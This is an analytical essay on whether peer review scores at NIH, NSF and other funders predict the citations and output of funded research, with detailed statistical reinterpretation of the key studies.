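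NIH staff also fund some applications that a strict ranking by score would leave out. These made up about 15 per cent of the awards in Lindner and Nakamura's data, ranging from 3 per cent at the National Institute on Aging to more than 30 per cent at some of the smallest institutes. Staff probably choose poorly scored applications that have something else in their favour, perhaps an unusual idea or a flaw that is easy to fix.

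Zimmermann and colleagues simulated student admissions to show how selecting on a combined score changes correlations. They gave applicants two unrelated marks, such as an entrance test and school grades, and admitted the 20 per cent with the highest sum. Among those admitted, the two marks had a correlation of −0.71, because anyone admitted with a poor test result must have had excellent grades. The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. Allowing for the link between the marks raised it only to 0.40, so in this example most of the fall came from ordinary range restriction.

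If programme officers can spot merit that a panel has missed, the grants they fund despite poor scores will do better than those scores suggest, and scores will seem less predictive than they are. Li and Agha saw signs of this in the roughly 1 per cent of funded grants that scored worse than the 50th percentile, among which worse scores went with more citations. But according to Fang and colleagues, grants funded as exceptions also tend to receive their money later in the year and often have their budgets cut, which would lower their output.

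### How much the objection rules out

Lindner and Nakamura concluded that nobody had yet carried out an appropriate test of NIH peer review. Such a test would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores, running them without changes prompted by the review, and measuring their impact in a way that gives credit for being right.

A correlation among funded grants cannot measure how well reviewers judge the whole pool. The true correlation is not necessarily higher, since smaller budgets for grants with weaker scores and the advantages of prestige could make scores look more predictive than they are. Studies of funded grants still have some value. Li and Agha deliberately studied only funded grants to keep the effect of the money out of the comparison. They also argued that NIH almost always funds in order of score, leaving little room for hidden selection, but about one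 award in seven is out of order, which weakens that argument.

Studies that include unfunded applicants also leave it unclear how well proposals predict outcomes. Gallo and Glisson found at least some evidence of predictive validity in 91 per cent of these studies, against 71 per cent of studies without unfunded applicants. Range restriction could explain the gap, but so could the effect of the funding on winners' results.

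### Designs that avoid the problem

Researchers can fill in the missing part of the range by following rejected work. This works best where people finish the work anyway, as with papers that a conference rejects. Wang compared the scores of 10,625 rejected machine-learning papers with their later citations, but could verify the citation records for only about 70 per cent of eligible papers. Rejected grant proposals are harder to follow because many projects never go ahead, or go ahead in a different form with other funding. Conferences also judge finished papers, which is easier than judging plans.

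*Relaxing the funding line* lets researchers see the results of projects that would normally go unfunded. During the American stimulus programme, NIH's heart, lung and blood institute funded 458 R01 grants that met its usual line and 165 that would normally have ranked too low. Danthi and colleagues (2015), whose study Wang summarises, found no clear difference between the groups in citation impact per million dollars. The extra grants were smaller and shorter, so the comparison has the weakness of any per-dollar measure, and finding no clear difference does not prove that the groups were equal.

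A funder could go further and pick some projects at random, whatever their scores. Schonemann and Heene proposed this for university admissions and asked why no one had tried it in the GRE's 70 years. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study that came close, in which learner drivers who had failed the theory test were also allowed to take the practical one. Funding even a small random sample of low-scoring proposals would reveal more about whether reviewers are right to reject them than data on thousands more winning grants.

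*Assigning ideas at random* controls for the researcher's prestige. Scientists normally carry out their own proposals, so a good result may be due to the idea or to the person. If researchers draw ideas by lot and get the same time and money for each, strong researchers are no more likely to get highly rated ideas than poorly rated ones. The comparison then tests reviewers' judgements of the idea alone. It cannot test how well they judge whether the proposer is suited to carry out the idea, which is also part of their job.

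*Carrying out every idea* removes range restriction completely, as long as researchers finish even the unpromising projects and report the results. Few funders could afford this with five-year biomedical grants, but it is feasible where an experiment takes weeks and needs little more than computing time. If researchers can choose how to test an idea, they must also be kept from improving the weak ones along the way. Otherwise, the original scores will again describe projects that nobody carried out.

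## Whether NIH scores predict what grants produce

Most of the evidence on NIH's reviewers comes from grants the agency funded, and the two best-known studies of those grants used the same records. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that better percentile scores were associated with more papers, citations and patents. Less than a year later, Fang and colleagues reanalysed three-quarters of the grants and concluded that scores poorly predicted which ones would be productive. The Scientist covered the first study under the headline *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*, quoting the economist Pierre Azoulay, who thought NIH was "doing a pretty good job", and the second under *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success*. Despite the opposite headlines, most of the numbers in the two papers are consistent with each other.

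### What Li and Agha measured

Li and Agha studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. New projects made up 56 per cent, and the rest were renewals, in which a laboratory competes for money to continue a project. The average percentile score was 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2. For each grant they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years of approval, and the citations those papers had received by 2013. They also counted patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers.

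They used Poisson regression, a method for outcomes that are counts. It assumes that each extra percentile point changes the expected count by the same percentage:

expected citations = exp(a + b × percentile score + effects of the control variables)

With all their controls included, Li and Agha estimated b at −0.0158 for citations. A score one point worse therefore predicts 1.6 per cent fewer citations, because exp(−0.0158) is 0.984. A score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse predicts 14.8 per cent fewer, because exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) is 0.852.

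Their main interest was incremental validity, which they call "value-added", so they ran the regression six times, adding more controls each time.

| Controls added at each step | Drop in citations for a score one standard deviation worse | Drop in publications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Study section and year, NIH institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Applicant's past papers and citations | 15.2% | 7.4% |
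| Applicant's degrees and years of experience | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| Applicant's past NIH grants | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| Institution's rank, applicant's gender and ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

When Li and Agha compared only grants from the same panel and year, the link between scores and publications weakened by about 40%, but the link between scores and citations held up. Differences between fields and years therefore probably accounted for much of the original link with publications.

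The controls for past papers test whether reviewers were only reading the applicant's CV. Li and Agha counted each applicant's papers over the previous five years and the citations those papers had at the time of review, so they used only information reviewers could have had. They also counted how many of the papers were among the most cited of their year and how many had the applicant as first or last author. Most of the link between scores and citations remained after these controls.

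The later controls account for subtler advantages, such as the prestige of senior scientists. Applicants who have won grants before may be better at writing proposals, and those at leading universities may have better connections. Adding these controls barely changed the estimates.

Li and Agha take that stability as evidence that prestige does not explain their result. This is reasonable, but their measures were crude. They ranked institutions by the number of NIH grants they received, and a list of past grants is a poor guide to what panellists think of a colleague. When they described publication records in much finer detail, covering ten years as well as five, the drop in citations per point shrank from 1.6 to 1.3 per cent. Better measures might have reduced it further.

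Comparing different kinds of applicant gives stronger evidence that reputation is not the main reason scores predict citations. Among scientists who had never led an NIH grant, each additional point of score was associated with 1.4 per cent fewer citations, almost the same as among those who had. Among scientists within ten years of their final degree, the figure was 1.5 per cent. These groups had less time to build a reputation, so scores should have predicted their results less well if reputation were the main reason.

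The estimate is more sensitive to how papers are credited to grants. When Li and Agha counted everything the applicant published in the following five years, whether or not the papers acknowledged the grant, the drop shrank to 1.0 per cent per point. They expected this, since many of the extra papers had nothing to do with the proposal. But a funder that cares about a scientist's whole output may find the lower figure more relevant.

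### The most-cited papers

Scores predicted rare successes better than ordinary ones. With full controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 5 per cent of their year, 19 per cent fewer in the top 1 per cent and 22 per cent fewer in the top 0.1 per cent. It was also associated with about 14 per cent fewer patents, including patents that cited a grant's papers. Private firms owned most of these citing patents.

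Better scores predicted more of the most-cited papers mainly at the very top of the score range. The average grant produced 0.05 papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent, or one for every 20 grants. Grants with percentile scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more such papers than those near the 10th percentile, a gap as large as the average. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the expected difference was only 0.0004.

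Li and Agha did not find that reviewers were similarly able to screen out papers that few people cited. Grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the less-cited half, and scores had no visible relation to the number in the bottom fifth. A good score therefore seems to indicate a better chance of a major success, but not fewer minor papers. This is evidence against the worry that panels favour safe, incremental work, but it covers only projects that won funding.

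### The same grants up to the 20th percentile

Fang and colleagues argued that Li and Agha's sample included many grants whose scores would no longer be competitive. NIH's paylines had seldom gone beyond the 20th percentile, so Fang's team kept only the 102,740 grants that scored at the 20th percentile or better. Within this group, each percentile point worse was associated with 0.132 fewer papers and 9.6 fewer citations.

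The link was real but very weak. Scores accounted for 0.78 per cent of the variation in results, a share found by squaring the correlation of about 0.09. A straight line could miss a curved relationship, so the team also used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It accounted for 0.98 per cent of the variation in citations.

Fang and colleagues then divided the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half, split at 128 citations. The average percentile was 9.2 in the more-cited half and 9.9 in the less-cited half. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. They calculate that if NIH funded only half of these grants, chosen by score, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58 per cent chance of being funded. That looks too high, because an AUC of 0.54 implies about 53 per cent.

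Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 334 (17 per cent) produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could save time by identifying the top fifth of applications and leaving NIH to choose among them at random or according to its priorities.

### How both results can be right

Li and Agha estimated how much average results change with the score. Fang and colleagues mainly measured how well a score predicts the result of a single grant. Outcomes are so noisy that single results can be hard to predict even when averages differ a lot.

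Li and Agha's estimate with full controls implies that a grant scored 20 percentile points worse than another, about the widest gap in the reanalysis, would receive 27 per cent fewer citations on average (exp(−0.0158 × 20) = 0.73). In their data, that would be roughly 265 citations instead of 364. But the average squared error of Fang and colleagues' random forest was 366,620, which implies a typical spread of about 605 citations (the square root) among grants with the same score. The expected gap of 100 citations is only a sixth of that spread.

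We can predict the result of the reanalysis from the original paper if we assume that citations follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Li and Agha's mean of 291 citations and median of 116 then give the logarithms a standard deviation of √(2 × ln(291/116)), or 1.36. Without controls, each additional point of score lowers the logarithm of expected citations by 0.0203, and scores in the reanalysis had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The correlation between score and the logarithm of citations should therefore be about 0.0203 × 5.6 / 1.36, or 0.084, with better scores going with more citations. The square of this correlation is 0.007, and the corresponding AUC is 0.54. Fang and colleagues reported 0.0078 and 0.54.

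Under the same assumption, the better-scoring of two grants 20 points apart would receive more citations only about 57 per cent of the time. The difference is much clearer in averages over many grants. The average for 100 grants varies by about 60 citations through luck, a tenth as much as the count for a single grant. As a result, 100 grants at the best score would average more citations than 100 at the 20th percentile nearly nine times in ten, though this figure is only approximate because citations are so skewed.

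Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* quotes two outside scientists on the original paper, and both comments are consistent with this arithmetic. The economist Lars Lefgren said the results suggested that reviewers "do on average have a clue". Jeremy Berg, a biochemist who had directed one of NIH's institutes, pointed to "a lot of scatter at every score".

### From the 3rd percentile to the 20th

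The two papers do disagree about one part of the range. Fang and colleagues concluded that scores between the 3rd and 20th percentiles do not predict citations. They compared the grants at each score with those at every worse score. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than every group with worse scores, but this was no longer true from the 3rd percentile on.

To pass that test, a group had to beat the group one point below it. The team's own slope implies that neighbouring groups differ by less than 10 citations on average. Most scores had about 5,000 grants, and the standard deviation was about 605 citations, so the difference between two neighbouring groups would vary by about 12 citations through luck alone. The test would therefore usually miss a steady decline of that size.

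A slope of 9.6 citations per percentile point implies a difference of 163 citations between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. The true difference is probably smaller, because the steep drop among the very best scores makes the whole line steeper. But Li and Agha let the relationship take any shape, and after adjusting for field, year and the applicant's record, they found that expected citations kept falling up to the 50th percentile. The evidence supports treating neighbouring scores as nearly interchangeable, but not scores as far apart as 3 and 20.

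Li and Agha's result also holds without the weakest-scoring grants. When they kept only grants at the 15th percentile or better, the drop in citations for each point of worse score rose from 1.6 to 2.9 per cent. At that rate, a grant scored ten points worse would get about a quarter fewer citations on average.

The reanalysis also did not adjust citations for the year of the award, so timing alone could have produced some of the link between scores and citations. Timing is unlikely to be the main explanation, because that link was slightly stronger after Li and Agha added their second set of controls. The slope for publications is more doubtful, because the same controls reduced it substantially in the full data.

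The missing adjustment may also understate how well reviewers predict outcomes. A study section ranks only the applications in its own area, so its scores can't account for differences in citation rates between fields, or for the extra time that papers from 1985 had to collect citations compared with papers from 2005. The reanalysis still treats this variation as something the scores failed to predict. Comparing grants within the same panel and year would probably raise the share of variation that scores explain, though there is no reason to expect that share to become large.

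### Studies of single institutes

Some smaller studies found no statistically significant link. One was Berg's analysis of about 400 renewals at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which Fang and colleagues cite as having found no correlation between scores and productivity. But Berg's column in ASBMB Today (2013), a magazine for biochemists, reports a correlation of −0.09 between percentile scores and citations, adjusted for the age of the papers. Better scores went with more citations, and the link was as strong as the one Fang and colleagues found in their own data. A correlation of that size is unmistakable in a sample of 102,740 grants, but in a sample of 400 it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

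Berg also averaged citations over overlapping groups of grants with similar scores. The correlation strengthened to −0.30 with groups of 10 and to −0.91 with groups of 100. Productivity fell by about 20 per cent from the best scores to the worst (between the 15th and 20th percentiles in this set). The −0.91 correlation is very weak evidence of how well a score predicts the outcome of one project, because averaging removes most of the differences between individual grants and 400 grants contain only four separate groups of 100.

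Berg wrote the column in response to a dispute over resubmissions. More than 2,000 people had signed a petition claiming that peer review cannot distinguish an application at the 5th percentile from one at the 20th. Berg's averages suggest that it can, slightly. He also ran simulations to estimate how much scoring error would produce the scatter he saw. He settled on a standard deviation of about 10 percentile points for renewals and more for new applications. With that much error and a cutoff at the 12th percentile, 29 per cent of the applications that truly belonged in the top 12 per cent would miss the cutoff on their first attempt. This estimate depends on his model, which had to assume that half of the grants were more productive for reasons unrelated to scoring errors.

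The renewals came from a set of 789 grants that Berg had analysed as the institute's director, in NIGMS's *Productivity Metrics and Peer Review Scores, Continued* (2011) and an earlier post. He ranked the grants from best score to worst and added up their citations in that order. If scores were unrelated to citations, one would expect the better-scoring half of the grants to have half the citations. He measured the departure from that pattern with a Gini coefficient, which was 0.096. If the advantage faded steadily down the ranking, a coefficient of that size would mean the better-scoring half had about 57 per cent of the citations. The coefficient was 3.5 standard deviations above what random ordering would produce.

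The pattern was much clearer for renewals than for new grants. Among new grants, productivity fell slightly until about the 12th percentile and then rose. Li and Agha also found a weaker link for new grants: each one-point worsening in score was associated with 1.3 per cent fewer citations, compared with 1.8 per cent for renewals. Reviewers of a renewal can see what the project has already produced, and Agha told Science News that more mature research is easier to judge. The figure for new grants is the better guide for a funder choosing among projects that have not started.

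Berg found that NIGMS's highly cited papers, which he defined as the top 10 per cent in his set, were spread fairly evenly across the scores. This seems to conflict with Li and Agha's finding that scores predict major successes best, but their clearest result concerned very rare papers. 789 grants would be expected to produce only about 40 of these, too few to show much of a pattern.

The heart, lung and blood institute (NHLBI) and the mental health institute (NIMH) studied only new grants. Danthi and colleagues (2014) found no association between scores and citations among 1,492 NHLBI grants, even after adjusting for many other factors. Doyle and colleagues (2015) found none among 1,755 NIMH grants. If the link at these institutes was as weak as Li and Agha's estimate for new grants, and scores were spread as they were in the reanalysis, the correlation would be about 0.05. A study of 1,500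 grants would fail to detect a correlation that small about half the time, so these results are weak evidence against a link.

A larger NHLBI study, *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), covered 6,873 new grants awarded from 1980 to 2011. They produced 62,468 articles, of which 22 per cent were in the most-cited tenth for their topic, type and year. Grants with better scores produced somewhat more of these top articles, but the scores predicted them with an AUC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Better-scoring grants also had larger budgets, and the number of top articles per million dollars was not associated with the score. The researchers concluded that studies of NIH scores reached different answers largely because they used different outcomes and asked different questions.

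Better scores might still lead to more citations only because they bring more money. Li and Agha tested this by adding the size of each award to their controls, and their estimate for citations stayed at 1.6 per cent per point. This is a better test of whether reviewers can foresee influential work than dividing output by the budget, which assumes that twice the money should bring twice the output. But output per dollar is more useful to a funder that could split a large grant into several smaller ones.

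### How far the results apply now

For most of the period Li and Agha studied, applications ran to 25 pages and reviewers scored them from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.1. NIH has since shortened applications to 12 pages and stopped using paylines.

Both papers found the clearest differences at the very top of the range, which tighter budgets have made more important since Fang and colleagues chose the 20th percentile as their limit. But neither gives much reason to prefer a particular application at the 3rd percentile to one at the 5th, because Li and Agha's main estimate implies a difference of about 3 per cent in expected citations.

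NIH's plan to report only broad categories would stop staff from reading too much into small gaps like that, but it would also hide larger ones. The top category would cover a quarter of all applications, and Li and Agha's estimate implies that expected citations fall by about a third over 25 percentile points. Berg (2013), in *Scientific approaches to science policy*, noted that productivity at NIGMS showed no noticeable drop-off even near the 20th percentile, and took this as a sign that NIH was leaving a lot of productive science unfunded. With a gradual decline, any cutoff in this range will exclude many projects about as promising as those just inside it.

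## What NSF and other funders' records show

NIH's records cover more than 100,000 grants, enough to detect even a weak link between scores and results. The best-known test of NSF's reviewers covers 40 projects. Studies at other funders are between these two in size, and some follow rejected applicants as well as funded ones.

### Forty NSF projects

Samuel Scheiner, who has worked in NSF's environmental biology division since 1998 (Amstat News, *NSF Q&A*), published the NSF test with L. M. Bouchie in 2013. They compared reviewers' scores and panels' rankings with the outcomes of funded projects. According to the results quoted in Yoder's *What we're reading* (2013), the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.29, but none was statistically significant, and they weakened when Scheiner and Bouchie analysed several predictors together. The size of the award was the only factor that predicted any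 outcome, and it predicted only the number of publications. An award one standard deviation larger went with 0.64 standard deviations more papers, perhaps because larger awards pay for more staff.

Gallo and Glisson give the sample size as 40 projects, so a correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.20, a study of this size would miss it about three times in four, and detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take nearly 200 projects. The highest correlation they observed was 0.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.55. This result is compatible with NSF reviewers having no ability to predict outcomes, or with their predicting them much better than NIH reviewers, whose scores correlated about 0.09 with citations among funded grants.

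No published study seems to have repeated the test on a larger scale. Outsiders can look up which projects NSF funded and what they produced, but NSF does not publish its reviewers' ratings. Even with the ratings, the analysis would be harder than at NIH, because NSF does not use percentiles and its programme officers have more discretion. Wang notes that NSF announced an Office of Metascience (the study of how science works) in September 2026. An office inside the agency could link ratings to results, but NSF's planned trials of reviewer overrides do not include an evaluation of outcomes.

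### Scores and citations at a biomedical funder

A larger dataset comes from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs review panels for other organisations. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) analysed 2,063 applications that the institute's panels reviewed between 1999 and 2006 for a biomedical funder the researchers were not allowed to name. The funder supported 227 of the applications. Most panels had about ten members, who scored applications from 1 (best) to 5. The researchers counted citations to the papers listed in each project's final report, adjusting for the papers' age.

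They sorted projects with identical scores into 21 groups of 1 to 30 projects and compared the groups' average citations. They describe the correlation between scores and citations as moderate, and report that scores explained 44 per cent of the variation in these averages. Berg's strongest correlations at NIGMS were also for averages.

Another of their tests allows a rough estimate for single projects. It compared citations for projects scoring 1.7 or better with citations for those scoring 1.8 or worse. The difference had a t statistic of 2.66 with 218 degrees of freedom, which converts to a correlation of 2.66 / √(2.66² + 218), or 0.18. Splitting the scores into two groups loses some information, so the full scores might have predicted citations slightly better, but they would still explain about 3 to 5 per cent of the variation between projects rather than 44 per cent.

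Timing may explain part of that, as it could at NIH, because applicants' average scores improved over the eight years and citations per project rose, even after the adjustment for age. Budget size is a less likely explanation, since larger budgets were not associated with more citations.

Before running these tests, the researchers removed one project with a good score (1.3) and an exceptional number of citations, so that it would not create a false trend. This was cautious, because including it would have made the reviewers look better. But 30 per cent of the projects produced 89 per cent of the citations, so a funder would care a great deal whether its reviewers can identify projects like the one removed.

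Gallo and Glisson later tested whether scores predicted which of the same 227 projects would publish nothing. A third published nothing. Their median score was 1.9, worse than the 1.7 median for the rest, so the reviewers had some sense of which projects would fail, but half of the failures scored 1.9 or better.

### Following rejected applicants

A study can include rejected applicants if it measures what each applicant publishes afterwards, whether or not the proposed project went ahead. Győrffy, Herman and Szabó (2020), in *Research funding*, did this for 13,303 proposals to Hungary's main public research fund from 2006 to 2015, 26 per cent of which were funded. They counted papers in journals ranked in the top quarter of their field. During the planned grant period, winners published 1.91 such papers a year and rejected applicants 1.31.

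Reviewers' scores predicted these papers only weakly, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.11 among funded proposals and 0.11 to 0.17 among rejected ones. Scores for the research plan predicted them no better than scores for the applicant. By contrast, the applicant's earlier rate of publishing in top-quarter journals correlated 0.62 to 0.79 with later output among funded applicants.

The comparison is unfair to the reviewers in two ways. First, chemists consistently publish more papers than historians, and such differences between fields help past output predict future output across the whole fund. Reviewers' scores benefit less from these differences because reviewers mostly compare applicants within a field. Second, the correlations appear to be for single reviews, but each proposal received about three. If Hungarian reviewers agreed with one another about as much as the UK reviewers described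 earlier, averaging three reviews would raise the correlation of 0.11 to about 0.16 and that of 0.17 to about 0.24.

The figure for rejected proposals is more informative because the grant money cannot explain the link between these applicants' scores and their later papers, although some may have found funding elsewhere or won on a later attempt. Reviewers apparently had some foresight about the researchers, though not necessarily about the projects.

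Fellowship programmes choose people more explicitly. *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008) examines two programmes of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). An expert interviewed each applicant, and a committee scored them. EMBO chose 130 of 668 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships in 1998, and 39 of 297 for a programme supporting young group leaders in 2001 and 2002.

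| Lead of successful over rejected applicants | Postdoctoral fellows | Young group leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published after applying | 31% | 31% |
| Citations per paper, papers from before applying | 53% | 41% |
| Citations per paper, papers from after applying | 22% | 49% |

The winners were already ahead when they applied. The postdoctoral fellows' lead in citations per paper shrank by more than half afterwards, as one would expect if the committee had relied partly on past successes that involved some luck. The young group leaders kept their lead, but EMBO's support may have helped.

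Bornmann and colleagues also estimated that between 26 and 48 per cent of the committees' decisions were wrong. Gallo and Glisson explain that a decision counted as an error if a winner's h-index fell below the median or a rejected applicant's fell above it. The h-index is the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Between 26 and 37 per cent of the decisions to fund were errors, which is respectable given that choosing at random would produce about 50 per cent. The rate for rejections, 32 to 48 per cent, means little because EMBO had room for only a fifth of the postdoctoral applicants. Even a perfect committee would have had to reject many applicants from the better half, and about 38 per cent of its rejections would have counted as errors.

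Later grants can be a misleading measure for fellowships, because winners may receive more of them for reasons unrelated to talent. Gallo and Glisson cite a study of an American award for clinical scientists in which 62 per cent of winners later received an NIH R01 grant, compared with 42 per cent of applicants who had ranked highly but missed out. Both groups had impressed the reviewers, so much of the gap could come from the award itself. Winners may also apply more often. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that early grants strongly predicted later ones at every funder studied, largely because previous winners applied more often.

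### Telling good proposals from the best

Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018) reviewed 105 papers in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* and concluded that peer review is "at best" a weak predictor of future performance. They repeat a remark by Fang and Casadevall, who also worked on the NIH reanalysis, that reviewers can usually identify the top 20 to 30 per cent of applications, but that finding the top 10 per cent is "impossible without a crystal ball or time machine". Gallo and Glisson (2018) reviewed 48 studies and concluded that reviewers can separate poor proposals from better ones, but not necessarily good proposals from great ones.

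In Small Pond Science's *Lessons from serving on NSF panels* (2017), a scientist who had sat on two panels thought the panels did their job well but were being asked "to do the un-doable" when they had to choose one proposal in ten.

Several funders' records fit this pattern. In the Netherlands, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff found that the social science council distinguished applicants with above-average publication records from those below average, but that within the stronger group, publication records were unrelated to who won. The best rejected applicants had significantly better records than the winners. These findings describe how the council used past performance and don't test whether it could predict later performance. The council may have had good reasons to prefer a strong plan from a less-cited researcher. In New Zealand, *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*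 (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) compared researchers funded by the Marsden Fund with unsuccessful applicants. Gallo and Glisson report that scores among the funded projects did not predict citations, and point out that these projects had already survived a first round.

| Funder | Whose judgement | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 40 funded projects | Reviewers and panels | Project outcomes | 0.12 to 0.29 |
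| Unnamed biomedical funder, 227 funded projects | Panels | Citations | About 0.18 |
| Hungary, funded proposals | Single reviewers | Papers in leading journals | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| Hungary, rejected proposals | Single reviewers | Papers in leading journals | 0.11 to 0.17 |

The correlations are low for every funder, and the differences between them are too uncertain to rank the funders. Range restriction alone would weaken the correlation among strong proposals, even if reviewers judged them as well as they judged the rest. In the NIH data, by far the largest set, citations differed most steeply with score among the top-scoring grants. The reviews' conclusion fairly describes how often a funder will be wrong about which of two strong proposals will do better, but it is less convincing as a claim that the scores of strong proposals contain no information.

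This conclusion also rests mainly on papers and citations. Of the 48 studies that Gallo and Glisson found, 69 per cent used publication measures, and only a quarter used more than one kind of outcome. Results for the same programme can differ depending on the measure. At a Swedish foundation that wanted research with industrial uses, winners published no more papers than rejected applicants, but they published in better journals, filed more patents and started more companies, though the sample was small and the grants were large. Among 69 homeland defence technologies supported by a US military programme, reviewers' scores only weakly predicted commercial success. Both reviews cover too few such studies to show whether reviewers predict usefulness better or worse than they predict citations.

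### Whether specialists predict better

Some reviewers may predict well even though these averages don't show it. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, obtained 16,636 individual evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of mostly medical research. They used a language model to measure how similar each proposal's title and summary were to the reviewer's publications, and called the most similar quarter of reviewer-proposal pairs "expert".

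The team had outcomes only for funded proposals, so it used a statistical correction for selection. It first estimated each proposal's chance of being funded, partly from how many applications the reviewer had to read that month. The correction works only if that workload affects the funding decision but is unrelated to the quality of the research. The team got similar results without the correction, which makes this assumption less worrying.

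Taking all reviewers together, scores barely predicted results. Experts' scores did predict them. Each step down in an expert's score, on a scale divided into fifths, went with about 46 per cent fewer citations, against a statistically insignificant 8 per cent for other reviewers. (Franzoni and colleagues give the expert figure as 63 per cent, but this treats a difference in logarithms as if it were a percentage.)

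Experts scored funded proposals in the bottom two-fifths of the scale in only 14 of 682 evaluations, so there is very little evidence on whether their low scores were right. Across 608 evaluations, proposals that experts scored in the top fifth typically received about twice as many citations as those they scored in the next fifth. Other reviewers' scores showed no such gap. The experts' result is one of the few signs that some reviewers can tell good proposals from great ones.

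The same experts scored proposals too generously. Franzoni and colleagues ranked the funded projects by citations, divided them into fifths, and measured how many places each reviewer's score was from the result. If results were random, a top score would miss by 2.0 places on average. Top scores from other reviewers missed by 2.0, and those from experts missed by 2.2. This seems to be because proposals reviewed by experts received fewer citations at every level of score. An expert could therefore rank proposals in their own area roughly correctly and still overrate the best of them compared with work in other areas. The researchers suggest that experts may overvalue their own topic, favour ideas they already believe, or deliberately promote their field. Averaging several experts' scores would not help if they share the same enthusiasm.

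Studies differ on whether specialists are better at recognising strong proposals or weak ones. Franzoni and colleagues found that experts were more accurate than others when they were negative, though this finding rests on few low scores. They also cite a 2017 NIH study by Danielle Li, in which panels with permanent members familiar with an applicant's work were better at recognising strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones. In Hungary, national reviewers predicted output better than international ones, but this may be because they knew the applicants rather than the topic.

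A reviewer's familiarity with the topic also seems to matter more than fame for predicting results. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence over which proposals won, but their scores predicted the results no better than other reviewers' scores.

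## Rejected, novel and risky work

A funder can see when a project it paid for disappoints, but it seldom learns that a project it rejected would have succeeded. Critics of peer review worry most about these missed successes and suspect that many are unusual or risky ideas.

### Near misses that got funded

The American stimulus law of February 2009 gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25 to 30 billion. NIH used part of it to fund applications that had scored well but that it could not otherwise afford. Danthi and colleagues compared 165 of these grants, all for heart, lung and blood research, with regular grants and found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar.

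That comparison was small. If citations varied as much among its grants as in Li and Agha's data, it would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a 14 per cent gap.

*Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) found a gap of about that size across the whole agency, which rescued about 4,500 projects in this way. The rescued projects had 13.8 per cent less citation impact per dollar than projects funded from the regular budget. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce articles in the most-cited 5 per cent, but no more likely to publish nothing.

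Park and colleagues compared the near misses with all regular winners, including those with the best scores, so their result does not imply a sharp drop in quality at the funding line. At the rate Li and Agha estimated, a difference of ten percentile points in average score would produce a gap of roughly this size. The gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues accounted for a few simple facts, such as the team's size, its recent grant money and its institution's record of winning grants. NIH may therefore have chosen well, but a funder could have made much the same choice without reading the proposals closely.

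### The case for a golden ticket

NIH spent this part of its stimulus money by funding proposals further down its existing ranking. Golden tickets are another way to choose a few extra projects. They give each reviewer one chance to overrule the rest of the panel. Supporters argue that when one reviewer loves a proposal and the others doubt it, its average score is too low for funding, even though the lone supporter may have noticed something the others missed.

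Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017 in a programme called the Villum Experiment. In the United States, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes testing them across the agency. A White House report also recommends testing them for high-risk proposals, according to *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report*, a notice from the American Educational Research Association. But the published study of Villum's scheme relies on interviews and surveys about how grantees perceive risk, so it cannot show whether the tickets picked better projects.

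Reviewers would often have a chance to use a ticket. Wang cites a Swiss National Science Foundation call in which at least one reviewer voted above the funding boundary for 53 of 239 unfunded proposals.

### A test on rejected papers

Wang tested the reasoning behind the ticket with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of papers it rejects. The study covers 10,625 rejected papers submitted between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, when reviewers could give only four different scores. Three to five reviewers usually scored each paper.

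Wang tested several rules for choosing which rejected papers to add if the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year, and compared the results with a lottery. Wang scored each paper by its citation percentile after two years among submissions from the same year, where a higher percentile means more citations.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
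|---|---|---|
| Best average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Best single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most variation between scores | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The last rule, which represents the golden ticket, ranks papers by the gap between their best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. A paper with scores of 8, 4 and 4 would rank above one with 6, 5 and 5, although both have the same average.

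Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 citation percentile points above those chosen by lone support, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.35 to 11.09. Citation percentiles had a standard deviation of about 26 points, so a paper chosen by average score would get more citations than one chosen by lone support roughly 58 per cent of the time.

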